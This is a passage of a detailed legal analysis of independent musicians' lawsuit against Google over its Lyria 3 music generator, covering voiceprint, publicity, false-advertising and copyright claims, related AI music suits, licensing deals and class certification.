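Harjani has already dismissed a BIPA claim that relied on a similar inference. *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024) concerned PhotoDNA, software that turns a photo into a code, called a hash, that a website can use to recognize copies of the photo. The plaintiff argued that making a hash of a photo of a person must involve scanning the person's face. In the passages that Google quotes, Harjani wrote that this didn't necessarily follow, because the hash might represent the whole photo rather than the face in particular.

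Tokens and latents also represent a whole recording. But Lyria 3 produces new voices, whereas PhotoDNA doesn't produce new faces, so the musicians have more reason than Martell did to think the software learned something about the face or voice in a file. They still have to explain why it would learn about each singer individually.

In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in the companies' favor. Meta's software could turn a face in a photo into a string of numbers called a "face signature". By Google's account, the court held that the signature wasn't a biometric identifier because it couldn't be used to identify the plaintiff. If Harjani agrees, the musicians would need to show both that Google measured their voices and that the measurements could identify them. But the Ninth Circuit's reading of an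 Illinois statute doesn't bind him, and that court ruled after seeing evidence of how Meta's software worked.

A more recent ruling against Meta is better for the musicians. Natalie Delgado accused Meta of taking voiceprints from Facebook and Messenger users. Meta argued that she had described only a "voice recording", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Natalie Delgado v. Meta Platforms* (2024). In June 2026, a judge refused to rule for Meta without a trial because the two sides still disagreed about whether the company had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes that voice data can be risky for companies if it could identify people, even if nobody uses it that way.

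The musicians haven't yet reached the stage of arguing about evidence, as Delgado had. Judges in Chicago have been fairly strict at this earlier stage. Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026) reports that in April 2026 one dismissed a claim over software for sharing event photos because the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that the software collected biometric data. Harjani will probably dismiss the BIPA count too, perhaps with permission to try again. The *Joint Initial Status Report* lists the collection of voiceprints among the major factual issues, which gives the musicians a small argument for seeing Google's files before the ruling.

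The rest of the BIPA count also depends on whether voiceprints exist. BIPA forbids companies to sell or "otherwise profit" from voiceprints, or to disclose them without consent. Google's lawyers say the first rule covers trading in biometric data, not selling a product developed with it. The words "otherwise profit" could reach further, but the lawyers cite decisions that read them narrowly. They object to the disclosure claim because the musicians don't name anyone who received a voiceprint.

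### Using a voice and imitating one

The Illinois Right of Publicity Act forbids using someone's identity, including their voice, for commercial purposes without written consent. Loevy & Loevy argue that training a commercial product on a singer's voice is such a use.

This argument will probably fail. In *Huston v. Hearst* (2022), a magazine publisher had sold a subscriber's details as part of a mailing list. The Seventh Circuit held that selling the details wasn't enough, because a person's identity "must help sell something". It repeated the point in May 2026, in the case of a man whose photo had appeared in a Facebook group called "Are We Dating the Same Guy?" Harjani had dismissed a claim by the same man a year earlier. Google doesn't advertise Lyria with Stan Burjek's voice, and presumably few of its customers have heard of him.

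The musicians' other argument fits AI music much better. In 2024, Illinois banned knowingly distributing a sound recording that contains an unauthorized "digital replica", an AI-generated voice that a reasonable person would believe imitates a particular individual's voice. A Lyria song that convincingly imitated Woulard might fall under this ban, even if it copied none of his melodies or recordings.

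But the musicians haven't identified such a song. Google's lawyers add that the company doesn't know what each user's song sounds like, and that Lyria 3 sends the song only to that user, not to the public. The second argument is weaker for ProducerAI, which has public pages for users' tracks. The first is stronger, but the musicians could get around it because the act also covers anyone who materially contributes to distributing a replica after learning about it. If Woulard reported an imitation of himself on ProducerAI and Google left it up, the company would have trouble claiming it didn't know.

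### The fame problem

All the plaintiffs accuse Google of false endorsement, or making people think that an artist sponsored or approved a product, under the Lanham Act. Lyria 3 accepts prompts that name an artist, and Loevy & Loevy argue that listeners could think the artist authorized the resulting track. They also cite Dream Track, which let YouTube users generate songs in AI versions of consenting stars' voices. In their view, this taught people to expect that artists have approved the AI songs that sound like them.

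That worry is reasonable for a star like Taylor Swift but harder to apply to Directrix, because people who have never heard of the band can't mistakenly think it endorsed Lyria. The Seventh Circuit made a similar point in *Martin v. Living Essentials* (2016), where the holder of a Hacky Sack record sued over an energy drink commercial that joked about breaking it. He lost partly because he hadn't shown he was well known enough.

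Voice claims also have to meet a demanding precedent. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Ford hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a car commercial after Midler turned the job down. The Ninth Circuit let Midler sue, but the right it described protects a "widely known" voice from being deliberately imitated to sell a product.

It might be enough for a musician to be known to a small group of people in the industry. Music supervisors who choose songs for television, for example, may know Magnus Fiennes's name even if the public doesn't, and a false suggestion that he had worked on a track could influence them. The musicians would still need to identify a real track and someone it misled. For the Illinois digital replica claim, a court would have to decide whether the "reasonable person" is a member of the general public or someone who already knows the singer. Independent musicians would have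 a much better chance under the second reading.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) shows that the Lanham Act is a poor fit for cloned voices, even when the cloning is clear. Two voice actors accused Lovo, a company that sells AI narration, of cloning their voices from recordings they had made for other purposes. A New York judge dismissed their Lanham Act claims. In the passage that Google quotes, he explained that the act protects a voice only when it mainly identifies a product's source, not when the voice is itself the product. He also found that copyright in a recording doesn't cover an imitation of the voice on it.

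Google's brief leaves out that, in the same decision, the judge let the actors continue with claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws. State law may therefore protect cloned voices where federal law doesn't. But these actors could point to particular synthetic voices on Lovo's website, and Woulard has no comparable example.

### Three statements about Lyria 3

The musicians' false advertising claim, also under the Lanham Act, targets three things that Google has said.

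- **It trains on music it has "a right to use".** Whether this is false depends on the license and fair use disputes. The complaint also traces the statement to a spokesperson quoted in the Los Angeles Times, and answering a reporter isn't obviously advertising.
- **Lyria 3 is "designed for original expression, not for mimicking existing artists".** This describes what Google intended, so one imitation wouldn't prove it false. Evidence that engineers had tuned the model to imitate particular singers might.
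- **Google has "filters in place to check outputs against existing content".** Loevy & Loevy don't deny that the filters exist. They argue that customers will wrongly assume that the songs are legally safe to use. Google's own warning about the filters' limits makes this harder to argue.

The musicians also object that Google hides which songs it used. In response, Google's lawyers mainly cite *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a business can sue over a rival's false advertising only if the deception itself caused the harm, typically by driving customers away. The musicians would have to argue, for example, that an advertising agency didn't license a song from Fiennes because it believed Lyria was legally safe. This is plausible because agencies worry about lawsuits, but the agency might equally have chosen Lyria because it was cheap. The claim will probably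 fail unless the musicians can identify a client who relied on one of Google's statements.

The two Illinois consumer claims largely repeat these accusations. Google's lawyers say they fail for the same reasons, and courts do often treat them together. But under the Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the musicians want only a court order and don't have to prove actual confusion or damages. Under the Consumer Fraud Act, they also call Google's conduct "unfair", which doesn't require a false statement. Google's short section on these statutes doesn't address unfairness separately.

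The unjust enrichment claim will probably succeed or fail with the musicians' other claims. Google's lawyers cite Seventh Circuit decisions holding that Illinois doesn't recognize unjust enrichment as a separate claim.

### Does copyright law displace the state claims?

Federal copyright law preempts state claims that concern the kind of material copyright covers and assert a right equivalent to copyright. Google's lawyers argue that nearly all the Illinois claims are copyright claims under other names. Their main precedent is *Baltimore Orioles v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1986), in which the Seventh Circuit held that copyright in the broadcasts of baseball games overrode the players' publicity rights in their televised performances. They also argue that BIPA would let the musicians take back the license they gave to YouTube.

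In the complaint, the musicians' lawyers at Loevy & Loevy anticipated the argument that federal copyright law overrides these state claims. A BIPA claim requires proof that a company collected biometric data without written consent, and a publicity claim requires the commercial use of someone's identity, but copyright infringement requires neither. The lawyers add that Illinois lawmakers clearly meant the 2024 amendments to cover AI imitations. That can't settle the question, because a state legislature can't overrule federal copyright law.

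The answer on BIPA seems right. If Google took a voiceprint from a recording that was already in the public domain, nobody could sue for copyright infringement, but the singer would still have the same privacy complaint. A license to copy a song is also not the written release that BIPA requires.

A Seventh Circuit precedent supports the musicians' publicity claim, and Google's lawyers quote it without mentioning the result. In *Toney v. L'Oreal* (2005), a model had allowed a company to use her photo on hair products for a limited time, but the photo stayed on the packaging after that time ended. The court let her sue under the Illinois publicity act that the musicians invoke, because her claim concerned her identity and not the copyright in the photo.

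A July 2026 ruling in another case against Google suggests where courts might draw the line between voice claims and copyright claims. David Greene, a former NPR host, says that the male voice in NotebookLM, Google's tool for generating podcasts, imitates him. Google argued that this was a copyright dispute about copying his broadcasts. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026). He sent the case back to state court because Greene's claims concerned the program's output and copyright doesn't protect a voice. Breyer compared the case to *Midler*, "but with AI rather than a voice actor". *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that the state judge has since refused to dismiss the case.

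The ruling only partly helps the musicians. Breyer noted that Greene's unfair competition claim would be preempted to the extent it was about the copying itself, and the argument that Google used Woulard's voice by training on his recordings is very close to a claim about copying. The digital replica argument is much less likely to be preempted because it concerns what Lyria produces. Greene could identify the voice he was complaining about, and journalists and users had told him it sounded like him.

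## How do other music lawsuits and licensing deals bear on this one?

The other music cases help the musicians. Sony found tens of thousands of its recordings in Udio's training files once it could search them, and a Boston judge let independent artists sue Suno over AI-generated songs without identifying any that copied theirs. But none of these cases tests Google's main defense, because the other companies don't have the license YouTube gets from uploaders. The licensing deals show that AI companies will pay for music to train on, though it isn't clear that any of the money reaches musicians without a label.

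### Who is suing whom

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counts 138 U.S. copyright suits against AI companies as of August 29. The music cases below are the most relevant to *Kogon v. Google*.

| Defendant | Who sued, and when | Alleged source of the music | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Universal, Sony and Warner, June 2024 | YouTube | Warner settled; fair use motions are due in January 2027 |
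| Udio | The same labels, June 2024 | YouTube | Universal and Warner settled; Sony continues |
| Suno and Udio | Tony Justice, a country singer, June 2025 | YouTube | Most claims against Suno continue |
| Suno | Woulard and most of the other Google plaintiffs, October 2025 | YouTube | No known ruling |
| Udio | The same musicians, October 2025 | YouTube | Moved to New York |
| Kunlun and Skywork, makers of Mureka | Attack the Sound and others, December 2025 | Unclear | No known ruling |
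| Udio | Sony again, July 2026 | Recordings that Sony found in Udio's files | No known ruling |
| Suno | Jason Isbell and others, August 2026 | Not the main issue; the case is about names and voices | New complaint filed in November |
| Anthropic | Universal, Concord and ABKCO, October 2023 | Lyrics in text datasets | Waiting for a fair use ruling |
| Anthropic | Sony and Warner Chappell, 2026 | Websites, datasets and scanned sheet music | No known ruling |
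| Suno, in Germany | GEMA, January 2025 | YouTube | GEMA won; the judgment isn't final |

Suno is attracting new lawsuits faster than anyone else. In August 2026, Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360, a regional Mexican label, sued both Suno and Bright Data, which collects data from the web. They dropped Bright Data in October without giving a reason, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026). In November, the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights sued Suno, as Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports.

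### What Sony found in Udio's files

Sony's lawsuit against Udio is the best available guide to what the Chicago musicians could gain from discovery. Udio had to give Sony access to its training data. According to AI Musicpreneur, Sony checked the data with Audible Magic, a commercial service that recognizes recordings by their audio fingerprints, and found hundreds of thousands of matches.

Sony then asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to add 30,442 recordings to its case against Udio, which covered 333. He refused on June 29 because document discovery was nearly over and the new recordings would have required much more of it (Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*). Three weeks later, Sony filed a separate suit over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Universal and Sony want to add about 60,000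 works to their case against Suno, and Suno's lawyers are citing Hellerstein's decision in opposing the request, Complete Music Update (2026) reports.

The same search should work on Google's files, if Google still has the audio. The musicians could supply their own master recordings, so it wouldn't matter whether they had ever joined Content ID. They should ask for the search early, since Hellerstein objected mostly to the timing.

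But Sony was much more likely to find matches, because a company with an enormous catalog will find some in almost any large music collection. A band with ten singles may find none. Finding no matches would be a serious setback for the musicians' main claims.

### The founders of Udio

Loevy & Loevy argue that Google knew its training was legally risky because it saw the labels sue Udio, which four former Lyria researchers had founded. Udio launched in April 2024, and Google released Lyria 2 while the labels' suit was pending.

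According to Loevy & Loevy, Udio agreed in its October 2025 settlement with Universal to dismantle its system and rebuild it using only licensed music. Warner settled in November, and Google released Lyria 3 three months later.

Google could hardly deny that it knew it might be sued. The industry was following the Udio case, and Google must have been especially interested. But that doesn't show that Google believed it was breaking the law. Udio settled before any judge had decided whether its training was fair use, and companies often settle for commercial reasons. By the time Lyria 3 came out, two federal judges had ruled in favor of AI developers over training on books. Google also believes it has a license, which Udio didn't.

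The Udio case is even weaker evidence about where Lyria's music came from. Sony accuses Udio of ripping songs from YouTube, but engineers inside Google would not have needed to do that.

Loevy & Loevy go further in their press release, *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*, asserting that Google "knew exactly what it was taking and who it belonged to". This claim relies on Content ID, and it would be true only if someone at Google had compared the training files with Content ID's records, which nobody has shown.

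Udio's founders could be more useful as witnesses. They presumably know what the first Lyria was trained on, and the musicians could question them under oath if the case reaches discovery. But they left Google before Lyria 3, so they may know nothing about the model at the center of the suit.

### The same musicians' earlier suits

The Google plaintiffs other than Kogon had already brought similar claims against Suno and Udio. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Udio face another lawsuit from indie artists over AI training*, those complaints combined copyright claims with claims under the Illinois voiceprint and publicity laws, much as the plaintiffs do against Google. The plaintiffs argued that even when a generated song doesn't copy anything closely, the companies supply cheap substitutes for licensed music.

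No judge is known to have ruled on the merits of these claims. Suno and Udio argued that the musicians had sued in the wrong place. Udio said it had no employees or operations in Illinois (Music Business Worldwide's *Udio seeks dismissal of indie artists' copyright lawsuit over jurisdiction*). Quinn Emanuel, which also represents Google, wrote the *Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint for Lack of Personal Jurisdiction* (2026) for Uncharted Labs, Udio's parent company. In early August, Judge Sara Ellis sent the case to New York, where three other suits against Udio were already pending, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Udio wins transfer of Woulard's lawsuit to SDNY* (2026).

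In January, Suno raised the same objection in its own *Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint for Lack of Personal Jurisdiction* (2026). Judge Andrea Wood isn't known to have ruled on the motion.

The case over Mureka has produced even less news. That isn't surprising, because suits against foreign companies tend to start slowly. The defendants, Chinese technology firm Kunlun and Singapore company Skywork AI, advertise Mureka as a "global AI music factory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Indie Artists File IP Lawsuit Over Another AI Music Platform* (2025). Law360's *Attack the Sound LLC et al v. Kunlun Tech Co., LTD* (2025) lists Joan Gottschall as the judge.

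In Chicago, Google has argued the substance of the claims, so Judge Harjani may be the first to decide whether this combination of claims works. His ruling could matter a good deal to Suno.

### What happened to Tony Justice's claims

Tony Justice's case is the most similar to this one among those in which a judge has ruled on substance. Justice is a full-time truck driver whose song "Last of the Cowboys" has more than eight million streams. Like the Chicago musicians, he accuses an AI company of training on independent songs from YouTube, though he has different lawyers.

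Suno didn't challenge Justice's claim that it had copied his music for training, but it did challenge his claim about its outputs, because he hadn't identified a Suno song that resembled one of his. On August 20, 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor in Boston let the outputs claim proceed. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*, Justice had supplied about 100 Suno outputs that copied or resembled other people's songs. Saylor thought it plausible that Suno had done the same with Justice's songs.

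Suno also argued that Justice could use its public tool and look for copies himself. Saylor replied that whether Justice could generate a copy now was a separate question from whether Suno had ever generated one. Google could make the same argument about Lyria 3, and Saylor's answer would help the musicians rebut it.

Loevy & Loevy have no comparable list of Lyria songs, but they could make one. If they could get Lyria 3 to repeat famous songs, they could argue much more convincingly that it had also repeated Kogon's. The inference would still be slightly weak, because models memorize hits more easily than obscure singles.

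Other judges may also require more from plaintiffs. In May 2026, Hellerstein dismissed independent musicians' derivative-work claim against Udio but let them revise it. This was probably Justice's companion suit. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) reports that he also dismissed a state consumer protection claim but kept the claim that Udio bypassed access controls on YouTube and Spotify. Saylor kept the YouTube circumvention claims against Suno in both Justice's case and the major labels' case.

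Those circumvention rulings are less useful against Google than they seem, because Google owns YouTube. The dismissal of the consumer claim is a slightly worse sign for the Chicago musicians, who make two such claims.

### Isbell's case about names and voices

Like the suit against Google, Jason Isbell's class action against Suno includes identity claims. Isbell, a Grammy-winning songwriter, filed it in August 2026 with David Lowery and two other plaintiffs. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that sixteen more joined on November 24, including the Chicks and the estate of the soul singer Sam Moore. They rely on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on the same Illinois voiceprint law as Woulard.

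A day later, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs had just replaced the complaint that the motion challenged, so she didn't have to decide whether their claims had merit. Suno can file another motion to dismiss.

The new complaint gives examples of output, which the Chicago musicians lack. The plaintiffs say that Suno's newest model, v6, produced accordion-led folk-punk when they typed "Franz Nicolay" and trombone salsa with Colón's name in the lyrics when they typed "Willie Colón".

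These examples are less conclusive than they sound. Suno says it converts artists' names into general descriptions of music. Software could use a web description of Colón as a salsa trombonist to produce trombone salsa without training on his records. Gemini could handle a prompt that named Magnus Fiennes the same way. To show that the software did more than follow a general description, the musicians would need a song that reproduced something particular about a singer's voice.

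The Isbell plaintiffs also argue that a record label's license to use recordings doesn't include the right to use an artist's identity. If Kelley agrees, the musicians could make a similar argument about YouTube's license, which mentions content but not voiceprints.

### Lyrics and Anthropic's guardrails

The publishers' case against Anthropic shows that a company's precautions can be used as evidence against it. In October 2025, Judge Eumi Lee let Universal, Concord and ABKCO pursue their claims about users who got Claude to print lyrics. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's guardrails detected such requests and notified the company. Lee reasoned that if this was true, Anthropic knew about specific infringements, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.

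Google's output filters might create similar records. But Judge Lee ruled five months before the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, and after *Cox*, knowing that users are infringing isn't enough to make a company liable for their infringement.

Lee's reasoning about financial benefit is more likely to last, since vicarious liability doesn't depend on intent. She found it plausible that the availability of the publishers' lyrics attracted customers to Claude. The musicians could argue the same about Lyria, but the publishers own songs by Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones, whereas probably nobody subscribes to Gemini to hear something like Directrix.

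Lee also let the claim about removed ownership labels proceed. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's founders chose an extraction tool called Newspaper because it removed copyright notices more thoroughly than the alternatives. Loevy & Loevy would need to find evidence of a similar decision at Google, but so far they can point only to what the software does.

The publishers have had less success with a newer suit over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed claims in that suit in November 2026 but allowed the publishers to try again. By then, Sony and Warner's publishing companies had brought their own case, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. They accuse Anthropic of taking sheet music as well as lyrics, partly by destroying printed copies to scan them.

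### Two rulings in Munich

German courts have been quicker than American ones to decide AI music cases. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in a case about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Four months later the same judge, Elke Schwager, heard GEMA's case against Suno. *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)* (Henneberg, 2026), a blog post, describes the court listening to six songs, each followed by Suno's version.

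GEMA won again in July 2026. The court ordered Suno to stop infringing, disclose its revenue and pay damages, though the amount hasn't been set (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*). Suno had relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyze them, but the judges held that it doesn't cover songs memorized inside a model, as Morrison Foerster explain. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* adds that Suno had used stream-ripping to take music from YouTube.

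Harjani could draw on the judgments' reasoning, but they don't solve the musicians' problems of proof, because Suno didn't dispute that it had trained on GEMA's six songs, and its outputs were close enough to the originals to play in court. Google faces more legal risk in Germany itself, because it offers Lyria 3 in German. If the model reproduces a German hit, GEMA now has a ruling it can cite. Denmark's collecting society, Koda, is also suing Suno in Copenhagen.

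### Who has signed, and on what terms

While the lawsuits continue, AI companies have been buying licenses.

| Date | Deal | What it covers | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Universal and Udio | Universal's music, for a rebuilt Udio | Ended Universal's lawsuit |
| November 2025 | Warner and Udio | Recordings and compositions | Ended Warner's lawsuit; price undisclosed |
| November 2025 | All three major labels and Klay | Recordings and compositions | Price undisclosed |
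| November 2025 | Warner and Suno | Warner's music, for new Suno models | Ended Warner's lawsuit |
| January 2026 | Merlin and Udio | Recordings from members who take part | Opt-in; rates undisclosed |
| August 2026 | BMG and Suno | Recordings and compositions | Opt-in for artists and songwriters; settled Suno's past use |

Unusually, the Los Angeles startup Klay got licenses from all three major labels before it had a product on the market. The labels' publishing companies signed too, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Sony, Warner and Universal sign AI music licensing deals with start-up* (2025). These deals weaken any claim that licensing is impossible, although three companies with huge catalogs are far easier to deal with than millions of musicians.

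The deals also restrict what users can do. Enders Analysis' *Major music AI deals* (2026) predicted that the startups would relaunch with services that enforce the labels' "red lines". Suno has since capped downloads and introduced watermarking and fingerprinting. Independent musicians have no one to negotiate such limits with Google, so the lack of a license may have deprived them of those limits as well as a fee.

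It isn't clear how much artists get from AI deals, even when they are signed to a major label. The American Federation of Musicians, which represents many session players, sued Warner over one of its AI deals, arguing that nobody had offered artists "compensation or credit" for training on their music. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports that Warner has asked the court to dismiss the case.

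### What reaches a musician with no label

Merlin is the most promising route to licensing money for independent musicians. It negotiates licenses for independent labels and distributors, and both can take part in its Udio deal, according to Complete Music Update's *AI music creation platform Udio signs deal with indie label licensing body* (2026). A musician without a label might therefore be paid if their distributor takes part. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio strikes AI licensing deal with Merlin* describes the money as going to labels and artists.

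But Udio hasn't published its rates or said whether it will pay for music it used before the deal, according to RouteNote, which is also a distributor. Payment for past use matters most to the Chicago musicians because they are suing over training that has already happened. If Directrix's distributor, EmuBands, signed a similar deal with Google, the band might earn a little from the next version of Lyria but nothing from Lyria 3.

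Suno says it built v6 entirely from licensed music, and its partners include Believe, which distributes independent artists' music. AI companies might also be able to license independent musicians' work through distributors, though Believe may not have included every musician who uses its services.

In the Udio case, Loevy & Loevy argued that the major labels' lawsuits mainly protect popular artists' catalogs, while independents depend on licensing income and have less financial protection (*Woulard v. Udio Complaint* (2025)). The settlements have largely confirmed this argument, since Universal and Warner licensed their music to Udio and dropped their claims while Woulard is still suing.

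### Google's own deals

Google has worked with the major labels on AI for years, but it has not announced a license specifically for training Lyria. YouTube named Universal as a partner in its Music AI Incubator in 2023. Later that year, YouTube launched Dream Track with Universal and Warner.

In October 2025 Universal signed a new licensing deal with YouTube. Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3* quotes Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, as saying the deal included "really important guardrails and protection" for artists and songwriters around generative AI. Guardrails sound more like limits on AI than permission to train it, but the text of the deal isn't public and could contain both.

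Google also has no known agreement with Merlin over Lyria. The "partner agreements" that Google says it respects are therefore probably with companies much larger than Attack the Sound LLC. The musicians should ask for these contracts in discovery. If Google paid Universal for training rights, Google would have a harder time explaining why it paid Kogon nothing. If Google agreed to leave Universal's songs out of the training data, it would have had more reason to use independent music.

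### Would a license requirement help Google?

Google might do well even if courts decide that AI companies need licenses. Complete Music Update points out that Google already has contracts with the music industry, a system for tracking rights and an enormous audience, all of which a startup would have to build or buy. The publication thinks Google would still prefer to win on fair use, at least in the short term.

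This argument seemed more convincing in March 2026 than it does now. Suno has since licensed music from BMG and Believe, and in June it raised more than $400 million. A well-funded startup can evidently afford licenses, but a new one with no money and no lawsuit to settle would have a much harder time getting them.

The best outcome for Google would be a ruling that training requires a license and that YouTube's terms already provide one. Suno and Udio would then have to keep paying for music, while Google could train for free on almost everything that rights holders upload to YouTube.

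## What could the musicians win, and for whom?

Google could pay the eleven plaintiffs the maximum award for every song they own with little effect on its finances. The suit becomes expensive only if Judge Harjani certifies a class. Even at the usual minimum award of $750 per song, a million songs would come to $750 million. He may well refuse to certify a class, at least one as broad as the musicians want. Even if the musicians win, those who registered their music late could get very little for the copying itself.

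### Who would be covered

Loevy & Loevy propose fifteen classes and subclasses, and a musician could belong to several.

| Subject | Number | Who would belong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recordings | 2 | Independent artists whose recordings Google used for its music generators, with separate classes for registered and unregistered work |
| Lyrics | 2 | The same, for lyrics |
| Melody, harmony and rhythm | 2 | "All persons or entities" who own them, again split by registration |
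| DMCA | 2 | Artists whose works carried ownership labels, and artists whose works Google took from protected services such as Spotify |
| Lanham Act | 2 | Artists whose names Google used to promote or provide its generators, and artists who earn money in markets where it competes |
| Illinois law | 5 | Mostly Illinois residents, with claims over voiceprints, identities, deceptive practices, consumer fraud and unjust enrichment |

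The firm's definition of "independent artists" covers estates, independent labels and any "other persons" who own exclusive rights in music, so it seems broad enough to include Universal. Harjani would probably want a narrower definition, because a company that negotiates its own AI deals has different interests from the Burjeks.

The class definitions exclude works that Google used under a written agreement that "expressly authorized" training. YouTube's terms don't mention training, so people who uploaded their own songs would stay in the class. Google's license defense would therefore apply to a large share of the members.

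### What helps and what gets in the way

Under the federal rules, a class must have too many members for separate suits to be practical, at least one important question in common, and representatives whose claims are typical and who will protect the other members' interests. Before the class can seek money, the judge must also find that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. The test is easier for a class that seeks only an injunction: Google must have treated its members alike, so that one order would suit them all. The musicians ask for both kinds of class.

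The musicians' best argument for a class is that they are suing one company, which presumably put every recording through the same software. The questions of whether Google kept the copies and whether compressing a file removed its label should therefore have the same answers for nearly everyone. A class also makes sense because few musicians could afford to sue Google alone over one home-recorded album.

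Loevy & Loevy also argue that Content ID's records and the music industry's standard codes can identify the owners. These records would help a lot in identifying musicians who joined Content ID, directly or through a distributor, but less with the rest.

Ownership is still likely to be tedious to establish. A song can have several writers, a publisher and a separate owner for the recording, and their contracts may contradict the public records. The effect of the license is another individual question, since it could depend on who uploaded each song and under which version of YouTube's terms. Loevy & Loevy could separate musicians who ran their own channels from those who used distributors, but it has not done so in any of the fifteen groups.

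The musicians must also show which songs Google used. Loevy & Loevy call this a "binary" question that dataset lists and download logs can answer. That is true only if Google kept such records or still has recordings that an expert could search, as Sony did with Udio's audio.

Chicago is a fairly good place to bring a class action like this. In *Mullins v. Direct Digital* (2015), the Seventh Circuit held that a class must be clearly defined by objective facts, but that plaintiffs don't have to show in advance that they can easily find every member. Judges in this circuit can also certify a class for a single issue, such as fair use, and leave ownership and damages for later.

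### The class that Judge Lee hasn't decided

The authors and artists suing Google in California have been trying to define their class for more than a year. In April 2025 Judge Eumi Lee struck their first definition as "fail-safe", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail-safe class allegations v. Google in AI lawsuit* (2025). The definition covered only people whose copyrights Google had violated, so if Google won, the class would have no members and the result would bind nobody. Lee let them redefine the class as people who owned a copyright in any work Google used for training.

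Two of the musicians' subclasses are flawed because membership depends on whether Google broke the law. One covers artists whose music Google obtained by circumventing access controls without permission, and the other covers singers whose voiceprints Google took without the consent that Illinois law requires. Loevy & Loevy could fix both by rewriting the definitions, and the main copyright classes mostly avoid the problem.

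The California plaintiffs then changed their class definitions again. Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks to Strike Class Allegations from AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in November 2025, Google accused them of "class-litigation-by-ambush" for adding two classes and three subclasses.

Lee heard four hours of argument on February 20, 2026. Google's lawyer, David Kramer, said the company kept no lists of the individual works used to train Gemini, according to Courthouse News' *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that this "doesn't make sense". Kramer also disputed what the plaintiffs owned, noting that Hope Larson didn't hold the copyright in the cover of her graphic novel. Miller (2026) reports in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* that Lee asked whether she could certify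 several classes to deal with Google's many licenses.

Lee paused discovery until she decides, and she still hadn't ruled in October. By then, seven textbook authors wanted to join the case and lead a subclass, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). Google argued that their points about textbooks showed why ownership, licensing and damages must be proved separately for each work. Lee has scheduled a January 6, 2027 hearing on their request.

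Google will probably make the same arguments in Chicago. William Patry, one of its lawyers there, was one of its experts in the California dispute over certification, where the plaintiffs tried to exclude his testimony. But Google's statement about missing lists concerned Gemini, and its records for Lyria may be better.

Judges have historically been skeptical of class actions over intellectual property, according to White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025). Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reports that in July 2026 a California judge was inclined not to certify a class of artists who accused Meta of letting advertisers use their work. She doubted that the artists' claims had enough in common.

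The authors suing Anthropic had an easier case. Judge Alsup certified their class in July 2025, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* that it would be "straightforward to prove the classwide wrong done". Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries that came with catalogs. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, a third pirated collection, whose files were harder to match to particular books. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) criticized even the class he approved, arguing that he had glossed over how publishing contracts divide rights.

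Harjani therefore seems much more likely to certify a narrow class than all fifteen groups. The most manageable class would cover registered recordings that Google's files show it copied. A class of musicians who uploaded their own songs would also be manageable, but riskier, because one ruling that YouTube's license covers training could defeat every member's copyright claim.

### Late registration

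Google relies on *Fourth Estate* to object to the copyright claims of Mell and the four members of Directrix, who sued over unregistered songs. In that case, a news organization sued a website that canceled their license agreement but kept the organization's articles online. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the organization had sued too early because the Copyright Office hadn't yet acted on its registration application.

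The five can fix this by registering their songs. Once the Office has registered them, the musicians can sue over both earlier and later copying, though judges disagree about whether they could amend the existing complaint or would have to file a new one. An application for an album costs about $65, plus $800 for faster processing. Nine months have passed since the musicians sued, so the Office may already have registered the songs. The main risk of filing a new complaint is that the three-year limit on copyright suits could exclude some older copying.

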